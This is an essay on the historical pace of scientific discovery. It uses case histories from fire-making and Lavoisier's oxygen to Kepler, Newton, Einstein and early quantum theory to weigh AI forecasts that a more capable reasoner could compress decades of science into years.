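# How fast can science go? Historical evidence on the pace of discovery, and whether a more capable reasoner could speed it up

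## The question and how the delay before a discovery can be divided

Some scientific discoveries took much longer than others. People were probably making fire more than 400,000 years ago, judging by the baked sediment, shattered flint and spark-making pyrite that archaeologists found at Barnham in Suffolk, as reported in Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2025). But no one could correctly explain burning until chemists worked out the role of oxygen in the 1770s, a wait longer than our species has existed. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms, describes things no one can see, yet it took only 25 years if we count from Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900 to Werner Heisenberg's paper of 1925.

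If a discovery was delayed because people lacked an idea, better thinking would have shortened the wait. If they lacked data, equipment, or the agreement of their colleagues, better thinking would have helped only to the extent that it brought those sooner. Historians and sociologists of science were arguing about the causes of delay long before computers existed, but the question now has practical importance because forecasts about artificial intelligence depend on the answer. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, and judging that prediction requires a view about what has been slowing biologists down.

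### Three delays

The delay before a discovery has roughly three parts. *Evidence delay* is the time from when someone asks a question until data exist that could settle it. *Reasoning delay* is the time from when sufficient data exist until someone develops the theory that explains them. *Acceptance delay* is the time from when a correct result is published until most specialists accept it.

In an invented example, a physician in 1700 asks why a fever strikes some streets of a river town and spares others. In 1750 the parish clerks begin to record the address of everyone who dies of it. In 1780 a surveyor working for the local brewers finishes a map of which streets drink from which pump. Anyone who compared the clerks' records with the map would now see that the deaths cluster around one pump, but nobody does so until 1810, when an engineer publishes the comparison. The physicians, most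 of whom blame bad air, do not accept the finding until 1825. The evidence delay is 80 years, the reasoning delay 30 and the acceptance delay 15.

In some real cases, one of these delays dominates. In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg cite Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which other scientists ignored for 35 years. This was an acceptance delay. They also argue that biologists could have found sexual recombination in bacteria (the mixing of genes from two parents) by 1908, though Lederberg and Edward Tatum found it only in 1946. That looks like a delay in thinking, since hardly anyone had considered the question worth asking. The Higgs boson is an example of an evidence delay. Physicists predicted this particle in 1964 and had to wait almost 50 years for a collider powerful enough to produce it.

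The division helps in reading the historical record, but relying on it too heavily would be a mistake because the three delays overlap. In the fever town, the map came late because no physician had suspected the water. A physician who suspected it in 1750 could have paid for a five-year survey and had complete data by 1755. So 25 of the 80 years counted as evidence delay were really spent waiting for an idea.

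This is common in science, because a theory often tells people what to measure and how to correct the readings. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, traces the point through the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In one of its examples, astronomers found Neptune because the observed path of Uranus disagreed with Newton's theory. In a less famous one, Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey derived a speed of light of 299,710 kilometres per second from electrical measurements in 1907. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge corrected their figure to 299,790, which agrees much better with the 299,796 that Albert Michelson had obtained with a rotating mirror. The measurement dates from 1907 but did not yield a usable number until 1929, so it is hard to give the evidence a single date.

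"Sufficient" is also hard to define, because data that are enough for one person can leave another with no idea. A better reasoner needs less data, so the evidence delay ends and the reasoning delay begins at an earlier date. Acceptance is also hard to separate from evidence, since specialists who reject a correct result commonly ask for more evidence, and sometimes they are right to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn denied that the process of thinking up an idea can be separated from the process of justifying it.

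### Dating a discovery and measuring a speed-up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes a narrow sense of "discovery", the moment of insight, and a broad one, any successful piece of science. The Victorian philosopher William Whewell used the word to cover three things: a "happy thought", binding the known facts together under it, and verifying the result. A middle sense is the most useful for measuring delays, in which a discovery is a finding or explanation, correct in its main points, that someone has worked out and made available to others. General acceptance comes later and has its own delay.

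Many discoveries have no exact date. Kuhn held that a discoverer must establish both *that* something exists and *what* it is. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, notes that Kuhn also tacitly required the "what" to be right, but never explained how right. Kuhn dated the discovery of oxygen only to between 1774 and 1777, "or shortly thereafter". A reasoning delay of two years may therefore result from the historian's choice of start and end dates, but a delay of two hundred years is too long to explain that way.

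Three more terms describe what happens when someone tries to speed up discovery. A *serial step* is one that cannot start until an earlier step has produced its result. In the fever town, the clerks and the surveyor could have worked in the same years, but the comparison had to wait for both. Amodei thinks a cure for cancer may take a minimum amount of time that no intelligence can reduce, partly because some experiments must be done in series. He also thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent of one another, so people could pursue them at the same time.

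A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the speed of the whole, so that speeding the other steps gains little. A homely example comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI. A shopper spends three hours on a trip for groceries, two of them on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72, because the hour in the shop has not changed. (Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, covers the general case.)

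The *compression factor* is the time a piece of progress would have taken at the old pace, divided by the time it takes at the new one. For the shopper it is 180 divided by 72, or 2.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, a factor of more than ten. To illustrate a factor of ten, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

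The possible compression is smaller in the fever town. If someone had compared the list and the map as soon as both existed, the discovery would have taken 95 years instead of 125, a compression factor of 1.3. If a physician had suspected the water in 1750 and ordered the survey, it would have taken 70 years, a factor of 1.8. Even a physician who thought of both the list and the map in 1700 would still have had to wait for people to fall ill.

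### Three ways to be more capable

A *capable reasoner* is a mind or system that thinks much faster or better than human scientists but has no special access to data or equipment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds in his book *Superintelligence*, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A reasoner can do what a human mind does in less time, so that the outside world seems very slow to it. It can be a large group of minds that does especially well on work that splits into parts. Or it can be better at finding explanations, and reach conclusions that humans in practice do not reach.

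Speed, numbers and better judgment do not substitute freely for one another. A physician who is sure that bad air causes the fever will mostly produce more theory about air, even if he thinks a thousand times faster than his colleagues. A thousand such physicians will do the same, though a larger group is more likely to include one who has doubts. Only a physician who is better at recognizing good explanations would look for a map of the pumps. Interviewing every household in the town, however, does require many people.

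Forecasts about AI tend to combine greater intelligence, higher speed and larger numbers. The "powerful AI" in Amodei's essay is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. Its owners could, to some extent, choose how to balance these. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that an AI company with twice the computing power can run more artificial researchers or give each one longer to think.

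### Two opposed positions

One view is that thought has always been the main limit on the pace of discovery. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of that name, calls human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. *If Anyone Builds It* applies this idea to experiments. It argues that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but that thinking can replace a great deal of testing. A good enough reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer. Failing that, it can look for a quicker test, run many unreliable tests at once and untangle the results, or build a device that works whichever way the facts turn out. The main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which astronomers first tested on new data at the solar eclipse of 1919. *If Anyone Builds It* puts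 the wait at eight years, though it was under four from the finished theory of 1915. It argues that the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury and careful thinkers could tell that it was right.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view in The Technium's *Thinkism*, using the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no one will learn how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take calendar time, and simulations don't remove the wait, because someone must check them against the real thing at its own pace. Kelly expects AI to speed up science but denies that discoveries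 will come in a rush. In his 2025 essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Duraisamy lists constraints other than insight: routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and the need to verify results and satisfy regulators. He adds that these depend on one another. Even AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins in seconds, needed data that he guesses took 100,000 PhD-years to gather.

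Both camps grant that experiments take time and that clever people need fewer of them. They disagree about how often existing data already contain the answer, and about how much thought can shorten the remaining experiments. Amodei rejects both extremes and expects a "messy admixture" that varies by field. He proposes asking, as economists do, how much a little more intelligence would add to each task if everything else stayed the same. He also thinks the answer changes over time, because a reasoner who lacks an instrument today can help build it.

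### Why nobody can test the question directly

Nobody can directly test whether a more capable reasoner would speed up science, because that would require running a stretch of history twice, with the same instruments both times and such a reasoner in only one of the runs. Historians sometimes study pasts that never happened. *Experimenting with the scientific past* (Radick, 2016) reports a teaching experiment meant to find out what biology and its students might be like if the early twentieth-century controversy over Mendel's ideas had gone differently. But that experiment varied what students learned and did not rerun the research.

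Case histories can often establish when a measurement existed and when the theory followed. It is harder to establish that someone could have made the discovery sooner. Zuckerman and Lederberg call a discovery "postmature" if the methods of an earlier time would have sufficed for it and scientists of that time could have understood it and appreciated its implications. They judge that the discovery of bacterial recombination meets these criteria. But they also report that, with the techniques of 1946, only five per cent of strains of the bacterium *E. coli* show recombination. A biologist who had tried one strain in 1908 would very likely have seen nothing and given up. Zuckerman and Lederberg acknowledge that postmaturity is a matter of "retrospective conjecture".

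The historical record also omits discoveries that nobody has made yet. If the data for some theory have been in journals since 1990 and no one has noticed, that reasoning delay is still growing. The average reasoning delay across known cases is therefore probably too short.

Statistics can reduce the bias that comes from historians picking their favourite stories. A *multiple discovery*, in which people or groups independently find the same thing, suggests that the discovery had come within reach, but not whether new data or new ideas made it possible. Studies of instruments and research spending can link discoveries to a better telescope or a larger budget, but people tend to spend money where they already expect results. *Crash programmes*, research efforts with unusually high funding, staffing and priority, are deliberate attempts to go faster, but they mostly add people and equipment,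 and governments choose them for problems that already look soluble.

Models and thought experiments can include a capable reasoner, but whoever builds them decides beforehand what it can do and what obstacles it faces. Machines allow something closer to an experiment, because a researcher can give a program the data available at some past date and see whether it finds the law that was discovered later. However, the researcher knows the law and therefore which data to supply, and the answer may also be in a language model's training text. AI systems now used in research work on problems whose answers nobody knows, which avoids this weakness, but no one can observe how long the same problems would have taken without them.

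## Case histories: from fire to oxygen, and from planetary tables to general relativity

### Using fire and making it

People used natural fires long before they learned to light their own.

The best-known early evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. *Microstratigraphic evidence of in situ fire in the Acheulean strata* (Berna, Goldberg and Horwitz, 2012) reports burned bone and plant ash in a layer about a million years old. A deep cave is useful for this evidence because wildfires do not reach into it. Two open-air sites in Kenya have burned material from about 1.5 million years ago, but the lumps of baked clay at one of them may have come from a natural fire nearby, according to *The discovery of fire by humans*.

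In June 2026, *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) moved the date of the earliest known fire in the cave further back. The team examined the bones of small mammals that owls had coughed up on the cave floor. They lit the bones with blue light and viewed them through a filter that blocks short wavelengths, under which burnt bone glows red. All 32 white and grey bones from a deeper layer glowed, and infrared spectroscopy also identified every one as burnt. The layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. Archaeology's *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago* (2026) reports that Michael Chazan, who led the work, prefers a date of 1.7 to 1.8 million years ago. The burnt bones show that there was fire inside the cave, which someone presumably carried in, but not that anyone could start one.

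The main evidence that people made fire at Barnham is two pieces of pyrite about two centimetres long. Pyrite is rare in the area, so the excavators think people brought it there on purpose. The heated soil and cracked flint show only that people kept a fire going. The soil is about 415,000 years old, and the earliest fire-making known before this find, at Neanderthal sites in France, dated from 50,000 years ago, according to Nature Asia. The people at Barnham may also have been early Neanderthals, according to Davis's *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, but the excavators infer this from a skull of similar age found at Swanscombe and have no human bones from Barnham.

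The first evidence of fire use is 0.6 to 1.4 million years older than the first evidence of fire-making (arithmetic). Each date shows only that the skill existed by then. The gap could be the longest reasoning delay on record, since stones that spark and grass that burns were available throughout. But pyrite decays in humid air, as *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* points out, so older fire kits may have crumbled away. The earlier fire users were also a different species from the later fire makers, and nobody knows whether they could have learned to make fire. This evidence is too uncertain for a usable table of delays, but the history of explaining how things burn does provide one.

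### Burning and the weight of air

In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl proposed that everything combustible contains a substance he called phlogiston, which escapes into the air when it burns. Bohning (1999), in *The Chemical Revolution*, shows how much the theory explained. In this theory, charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston. A metal roasted in air turns into a powder, its calx, because it has lost phlogiston, and heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. A candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more phlogiston.

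Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining changes in weight. Wood gets lighter when it burns, and chemists could assume that the rest had escaped into the atmosphere. Metals get heavier, and the University of Waterloo's *2019 International Year of the Periodic Table* notes that this was harder to explain by a loss of phlogiston. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. A physician in Dijon wrote that it gave "wings to the earthly molecules".

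The historian Henry Guerlac argues in *Lavoisier—The Crucial Year* (1961) that chemists did not have a clear refutation of the phlogiston theory in the century before Lavoisier, because they still disagreed about whether metals gain weight when roasted. Sixteenth-century writers knew that lead does. In 1630 the French physician Jean Rey explained the gain by air sticking to the calx, the powder left after roasting, as water clings to sand. Robert Boyle reported gains for copper, tin, lead, steel and zinc in 1673. But other competent people disputed these findings. Simon Boulduc found that antimony lost weight. The Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave, the great authority of his day, suspected that the extra weight came from the vessels or the fuel. In 1753 Rudolph Vogel concluded from his own experiments that only lead gains weight. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a lawyer in Dijon who had taught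 himself chemistry, settled the matter with careful roastings around 1770. He also explained some of the earlier failures. Boulduc's antimony, for example, had been a quarter sulphur, which burned off.

Even with the weights settled, a chemist could make little progress without a way to collect gases. When he burned charcoal, nearly all of the product escaped up the chimney, so his balance showed a loss, as Stahl's theory predicted. When he roasted lead, the solid product weighed about a tenth more than the metal. Something had been added, but it could have been air, particles of fire, fumes from the fuel or flakes of the crucible. Boyle favoured fire. The chemist could try sealing the vessel to keep these out. Guyton heated copper for five hours in a porcelain pot whose lid had fused shut, and the copper barely changed. This showed that roasting needs air, but a follower of Stahl could reply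 that the small amount of air in the pot had become saturated with phlogiston. To get further, the chemist had to collect the air and measure it before and after heating.

*Experimental chemistry of airs* describes the apparatus for collecting gases that the English clergyman Stephen Hales built in the 1720s. A tube leads from the heated substance into an upside-down vessel full of water, standing in a trough. The gas bubbles up and pushes the water out, and the space it fills gives its volume. Hales heated red lead, a calx of lead, and collected a gas that must have been largely oxygen. But he took all gases for ordinary air and did not test whether a candle burned differently in this one. In 1756 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black showed that limestone and similar substances contain a gas with its own chemical properties, which he called fixed air (carbon dioxide), and that its weight must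 be counted when comparing the weights of substances before and after a reaction. In 1766 Henry Cavendish described another gas, inflammable air (hydrogen).

Antoine Lavoisier took up the problem in 1772, at 28, with no earlier interest in burning. That February he heard a colleague read a long report on Guyton's results at the Paris Academy of Sciences. By 8 August he was writing that air might be a component of metals. In late October he found that phosphorus and sulphur take up air and gain weight as they burn. Within about a week he had also turned a calx of lead back into metal inside Hales's apparatus and collected a large volume of gas. He recorded the result in a sealed note dated 1 November. Guerlac thinks the clue came from metalworking, where assayers knew that lead calx foams when it turns back into metal. A 1730 textbook warned them to heat it gently because of this foaming,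 which is caused by escaping gas.

Lavoisier still didn't know which gas the calx contained. Heating lead calx with charcoal gave misleading results, because the charcoal combines with the oxygen and releases mostly fixed air (carbon dioxide). Mercury calx is more helpful because heat alone turns it back into metal. Joseph Priestley got oxygen from it in 1774, after Carl Wilhelm Scheele had already isolated the gas in Sweden. Priestley saw a candle burn brilliantly in it and told Lavoisier about it in Paris the same year. He accepted the phlogiston theory, so he called the gas dephlogisticated air.

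Lavoisier's textbook of 1789 describes an experiment showing that the metal gained what the air lost. He heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. Red calx formed, and the air shrank by 7 or 8 cubic inches and would no longer support a flame. He then heated the calx more strongly and got back 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle blazed. Bohning credits the same textbook with the first definition of the conservation of mass, but Guerlac finds the principle stated in Rey's essays of 1630 and already in use among chemists. Lavoisier's advance was to apply it consistently to gases as well as solids and liquids.

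Lavoisier proposed his theory in 1777 and attacked phlogiston openly in 1783. One good objection remaining was that metals dissolving in acid give off inflammable air, which looked very much like escaping phlogiston. Also in 1783, he showed that water is a compound of oxygen and inflammable air, so the gas could come from the water. By 1791 he wrote that all the young chemists had adopted his theory, though Priestley never did.

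| How "sufficient data" is dated | Question | Data | Theory | Acceptance | Evidence delay | Reasoning delay | Acceptance delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priestley's gas | 1630 | 1774 | 1777 | 1791 | 144 | 3 | 14 |
| Hales's apparatus | 1630 | 1727 | 1777 | 1791 | 97 | 50 | 14 |

*Delays in years; arithmetic from the dates.*

In the second row, data count as available once someone could have collected them. By 1727 chemists had the trough, strong burning lenses and red mercury calx, which the Academy chemist Wilhelm Homberg had described in 1705 as heavier than the metal. Nobody combined them for almost fifty years, partly because chemists did not know of each other's work. A French medical journal printed a short version of Black's paper in 1758 with a footnote dismissing it, and French chemists had no reliable translation until 1773. Someone who had read the English gas chemists,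 the German assaying manuals and the Paris memoirs together would have had a large advantage over every chemist of the 1760s without doing any new experiments. Experiments would still have been necessary, but the decisive ones took days or weeks.

### From Copernicus to Newton

Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543. It put the planets in the right order but kept the ancient assumption that heavenly motions are combinations of circles, and its predictions were not much better than those of Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose system it replaced. Mars could be several degrees away from where the tables put it. Nobody could tell what was wrong because the observations were poor too. Copernicus would have been pleased with an accuracy of ten arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty across.)

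The Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe reached an accuracy of about one arcminute without a telescope. He used very large instruments, checked them against each other, and observed planets all along their paths instead of only at special moments. In 1576 King Frederick II gave him the island of Hven and an income to build an observatory there. The cost is commonly estimated at around one per cent of the crown's revenue. The next king cut his funding, and Tycho left Denmark in 1597. When he died in Prague in 1601, his records passed to his assistant Johannes Kepler.

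Kepler had started on Mars the year before. His first good model used a circular orbit and matched the direction of Mars to about two arcminutes, but it gave the wrong distance from the Sun. When he corrected the distance, the direction was off by up to eight arcminutes. He could have blamed the observer if the observations had been anyone else's, but he trusted Tycho's, so he gave up the circle.

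To find the real shape of the orbit, Kepler needed points on it, which he got by triangulation. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, but the Earth, which takes 365 days to go round the Sun, is then somewhere else. Two sightings 687 days apart therefore give two lines that cross at Mars. Kepler needed pairs of observations with exactly that gap, so he depended on twenty years of records. He tried one egg-shaped curve after another before settling in 1605 on an ellipse less than half a per cent narrower than a circle. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, put the search at four years. He published the book in 1609, after quarrels with Tycho's heirs over the data.

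Ten years later Kepler added a rule connecting the planets: the square of the time T a planet takes to go round is proportional to the cube of its average distance r from the Sun. Much of Newton's law can be derived from this rule. A body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, a formula Christiaan Huygens published in 1673. Since the speed v is 2πr/T, the acceleration is 4π²r/T². By Kepler's rule T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r², which means the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance.

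Isaac Newton showed in the *Principia* (1687) that an inverse-square pull produces Kepler's ellipses as well as circular orbits, and that the same force makes things fall on Earth. He checked this using the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so the Moon should fall towards the Earth in one minute as far as a stone falls in one second, about 4.9 metres, and it does. When Newton first tried a similar comparison in the 1660s, the numbers agreed only roughly, partly because he used too small a figure for the size of the Earth. Jean Picard published a more accurate figure in 1671.

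| Discovery, and how "sufficient data" is dated | Question | Data | Theory | Acceptance | Evidence delay | Reasoning delay | Acceptance delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical orbits: Tycho's records | 1543 | 1601 | 1609 | about 1660 | 58 | 8 | about 51 |
| Gravitation: Picard's Earth | 1609 | 1671 | 1687 | about 1740 | 62 | 16 | about 53 |
| Gravitation: Kepler's third law | 1609 | 1619 | 1687 | about 1740 | 10 | 68 | about 53 |

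*Delays in years; arithmetic from the dates. The acceptance dates are rough.*

The discovery that Mars follows an ellipse had to wait for more accurate observations. A far better reasoner than Kepler, working in 1550, could have thought of ellipses, which the Greeks had described, but could not have shown that Mars follows one, because the difference between an ellipse and the best circular model was smaller than the errors in the observations then available. Such a reasoner could have designed Tycho's observing programme thirty years early, but would still have needed royal funding and time to gather the data, since Mars is best placed for observation only about every 26 months.

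Gravitation is a less clear case. Kepler published his third law in 1619, but deriving a force from it required a theory of motion that Galileo, Descartes and Huygens were still working out. Much of the 68 years before Newton's Principia therefore went into developing ideas, and a capable reasoner with Kepler's book might have saved decades.

The Earth's motion could also be tested by parallax. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Tycho looked for this shift, didn't find it, and took its absence as a reason to believe that the Earth stands still. This was a reasonable inference given what people then believed about the distance of the stars. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about a third of an arcsecond for the star 61 Cygni, roughly one two-hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected. By then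 astronomers had taken the Earth's motion for granted for well over a century. If we count parallax as the sufficient evidence, the evidence delay from Copernicus is 295 years (1543 to 1838), and the acceptance delay is negative because acceptance came first.

### Mercury, Einstein and the eclipse

Mercury's orbit slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves forward by about 574 arcseconds per century, by modern figures. The pull of the other planets explains 531 of them. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that Newton's theory left 38 arcseconds per century unexplained, and the American Simon Newcomb later raised this to 43. At that rate the discrepancy takes about 140 years to reach one arcminute, roughly the precision of Tycho's observations. Le Verrier found it from the recorded times of Mercury's crossings of the Sun's face between 1697 and 1848. These crossings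 happen only 13 or 14 times a century, so generations of astronomers had to record them before he could analyse them.

Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet closer to the Sun, soon named Vulcan, caused the extra motion in Mercury's orbit. The idea was plausible because he had predicted Neptune by the same reasoning, and observers searched for Vulcan for decades. Others very slightly adjusted the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, or supposed that dust near the Sun caused the extra motion. The measurements were accurate, but several explanations could fit them.

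The successful explanation came from Albert Einstein, who had started with a different problem. In 1907 he was trying to fit gravity into his theory of relativity, which at that point covered only motion without gravity. He noticed that a person in free fall does not feel his own weight, so gravity and acceleration might be two descriptions of one thing. In 1911 he used this idea to predict that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. This is about half the correct value, because the calculation allowed for gravity slowing clocks but not for gravity curving space, which bends the light by the same amount again. The early prediction was 2GM/(c²R) and the later one was 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds, where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light.

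Einstein did not know the mathematics he needed to describe curved space. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and around 1900 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published methods for writing equations that hold in any system of coordinates. Einstein learned about this work in 1912 from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Their first joint theory, in 1913, was wrong. It gave Mercury an extra 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43, but Einstein kept it for two more years. In November 1915 he found the right equations. For an orbit of average radius a and eccentricity e (a measure of how elongated it is), they predict an extra turn of 6πGM/(c²a(1−e²)) per revolution, with no adjustable parameters. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 revolutions it makes in a century.

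The mathematician David Hilbert nearly found the equations at the same time. He presented his version in Göttingen on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations in Berlin. Historians who examined Hilbert's printer's proofs in the 1990s concluded that they lacked the final equations, though part of one sheet is missing and there is still some dispute. Hilbert's work suggests that the last step did not depend on Einstein alone. It is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer.

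The starlight test requires a total eclipse, because otherwise no one can photograph stars so close to the Sun. Rain stopped an Argentine expedition to Brazil from making the test in 1912. In August 1914 the German astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea, where the Russians interned him because war had just broken out. An American party under William Campbell met clouds near Kyiv and had to leave its best instruments behind, and its results from the 1918 eclipse were inconclusive. These failures were lucky for Einstein's reputation, because good photographs in 1914 would have shown twice the bending he was then predicting. Such photographs might also have helped him find, a year earlier, what his theory was missing.

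British astronomers succeeded in measuring the Sun's bending of starlight during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds, and another on the island of Príncipe gave 1.61, with larger errors. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to half the value general relativity predicts, but the astronomers gave it little weight because its images were out of focus. A re-measurement of those plates in 1979 gave about 1.55, which supports that decision, though some people's unease about it was understandable. Campbell's group settled the matter for most astronomers with results from the 1922 eclipse.

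| What counts as the question | Question | Data | Theory | Acceptance | Evidence delay | Reasoning delay | Acceptance delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Newton's law exact? | 1687 | 1859 | 1915 | about 1923 | 172 | 56 | about 8 |
| Why does Mercury's orbit turn too fast? | 1859 | 1859 | 1915 | about 1923 | 0 | 56 | about 8 |
| How does gravity fit with relativity? | 1907 | already there | 1915 | about 1923 | 0 | 8, from the question | about 8 |

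*Delays in years; arithmetic from the dates.*

Whether the eclipse was necessary depends on how much the Mercury result should have counted. If Anyone Builds It calls the demand for new observations a "crutch" for a civilization whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. This seems largely right for Mercury. The discrepancy in its orbit was already known, but Einstein could not have tuned his equations to produce it, and his previous theory had failed to match it. But a physicist in 1916 had never seen the calculation done before, knew that dust near the Sun might explain the discrepancy instead, and remembered that Einstein had already changed his mind about the equations, so it was reasonable to wait for a second kind of evidence. A more capable reasoner would have needed less of that evidence and would probably have dropped the 1913 theory sooner.

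### Start dates, hindsight and successful people

The tables would make human reasoning look worse if they all started when someone first wondered about the subject. Someone at Barnham may have wondered why wood burns, and counting from then gives an evidence delay of 400,000 years. A late start date, such as 1907 for general relativity, removes nearly all the delay. Neither choice is a mistake. Einstein could not have asked his question before special relativity existed, and asking it was a large part of the achievement.

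Lavoisier went from his August memorandum to the sealed note in under three months, and needed about five more years for the full theory. Kepler took about five years to reach the ellipse, and Einstein took eight to reach his equations. A mind that did the same work a thousand times faster would have saved those years and little else. Saving the fifty years after Hales or the decades after Kepler's third law would have required someone to take up the right question earlier. These larger savings are the hardest to establish, because we know in hindsight which question was right.

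Guerlac's account of the metals is a good warning against hindsight. Boyle's results look sufficient to us because we know they were correct. A chemist in 1765 had Boyle's results and conflicting ones from Vogel and Boulduc, and could tell which were right only by repeating the work. Astronomers were in a similar position. When Newcomb reviewed the planets in 1895, Mercury's orbit disagreed with theory, but so did the orbit of Venus and, by a smaller amount, that of Mars. The Venus and Mars discrepancies later turned out to need no new physics, so a brilliant theorist who tried to explain every anomaly on the list in 1895 would have been explaining some errors.

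Participants' own accounts are not always reliable either. Lavoisier's sealed note implies that phosphorus and sulphur led him to metals, and historians believed him until Guerlac found that the August memorandum mentions metals but not phosphorus. Camps-Valls and colleagues report the view that even "the Scientific Revolution" may be partly a construction of twentieth-century intellectuals. With boundaries that loose, it is easy to pick start and end dates that make a period look fast.

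Kepler, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein, the subjects of these case histories, were right. Le Verrier was at least as careful as any of them and had better data than Kepler, but he spent his last years pursuing Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Kepler himself never really gave up the mistaken theory he published in 1596, which explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. If we counted the hours that very able people have spent reasoning well from good data to wrong theories like these, extra thinking would look less productive than it does in the four cases here. Nobody has made that count, and most of the people it would include left no major work to study.

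## Case history: from heat radiation to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics grew out of a question Gustav Kirchhoff asked in 1859 about the glow of hot objects. It took almost seventy years to get from there to Paul Dirac's equation of 1928, and the records show in some detail what physicists did in that time.

### Kirchhoff's question

A poker in a fire glows dull red, then orange, then almost white. At every temperature it gives off radiation at a mixture of wavelengths, including infrared wavelengths, which are too long for the eye to see. As the poker heats up, the radiation gets stronger and shifts towards shorter wavelengths. The German physicist Kirchhoff asked how the strength of the radiation at each wavelength depends on the temperature.

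Kirchhoff showed that a hot body's material makes no difference to its radiation if the body is black, meaning that it absorbs all radiation that falls on it. Suppose an iron box and a porcelain box, both closed and equally hot, share a small window that lets only one wavelength through. If the iron box contained more radiation of that wavelength, energy would flow into the porcelain box and warm it while the iron cooled. Heat does not flow by itself between equally hot bodies, so the radiation in the two boxes must match at every wavelength. At each temperature, the amount of radiation at each wavelength therefore follows the same curve in every closed box, whatever its walls are made of. Kirchhoff did not know the curve's shape.

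The box also provides a way to measure the curve. Light that enters a small hole in a hot box bounces around until the walls absorb it, so the hole is black. The light that comes out is a sample of the radiation inside.

In 1879 Josef Stefan inferred from measurements that the total radiation grows as the fourth power of the temperature, measured from absolute zero, and Ludwig Boltzmann derived the rule in 1884. Wilhelm Wien showed in 1893 that the wavelength at which the radiation is strongest is inversely proportional to the temperature. At 1,500 kelvin (K), or about 1,230 °C, this wavelength is near 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), roughly three times that of red light. Most of the curve is in the infrared, so tracing it required an instrument that measures invisible radiation.

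### Lamps, instruments and money

The American astronomer Samuel Langley invented the instrument to study the Sun. His bolometer of 1881 contained thin strips of blackened platinum. Radiation warmed one strip, which changed its electrical resistance, and comparing it with a shaded strip gave the amount of heat. Langley could detect a warming of a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

The money came from German industry and the German state. In 1884 the electrical manufacturer Werner Siemens offered the government a plot in Charlottenburg, next to Berlin, for an institute of precision measurement. According to *Die Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt*, the land was worth half a million marks. The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (roughly, Imperial Institute of Physics and Technology) opened in 1887 under the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz.

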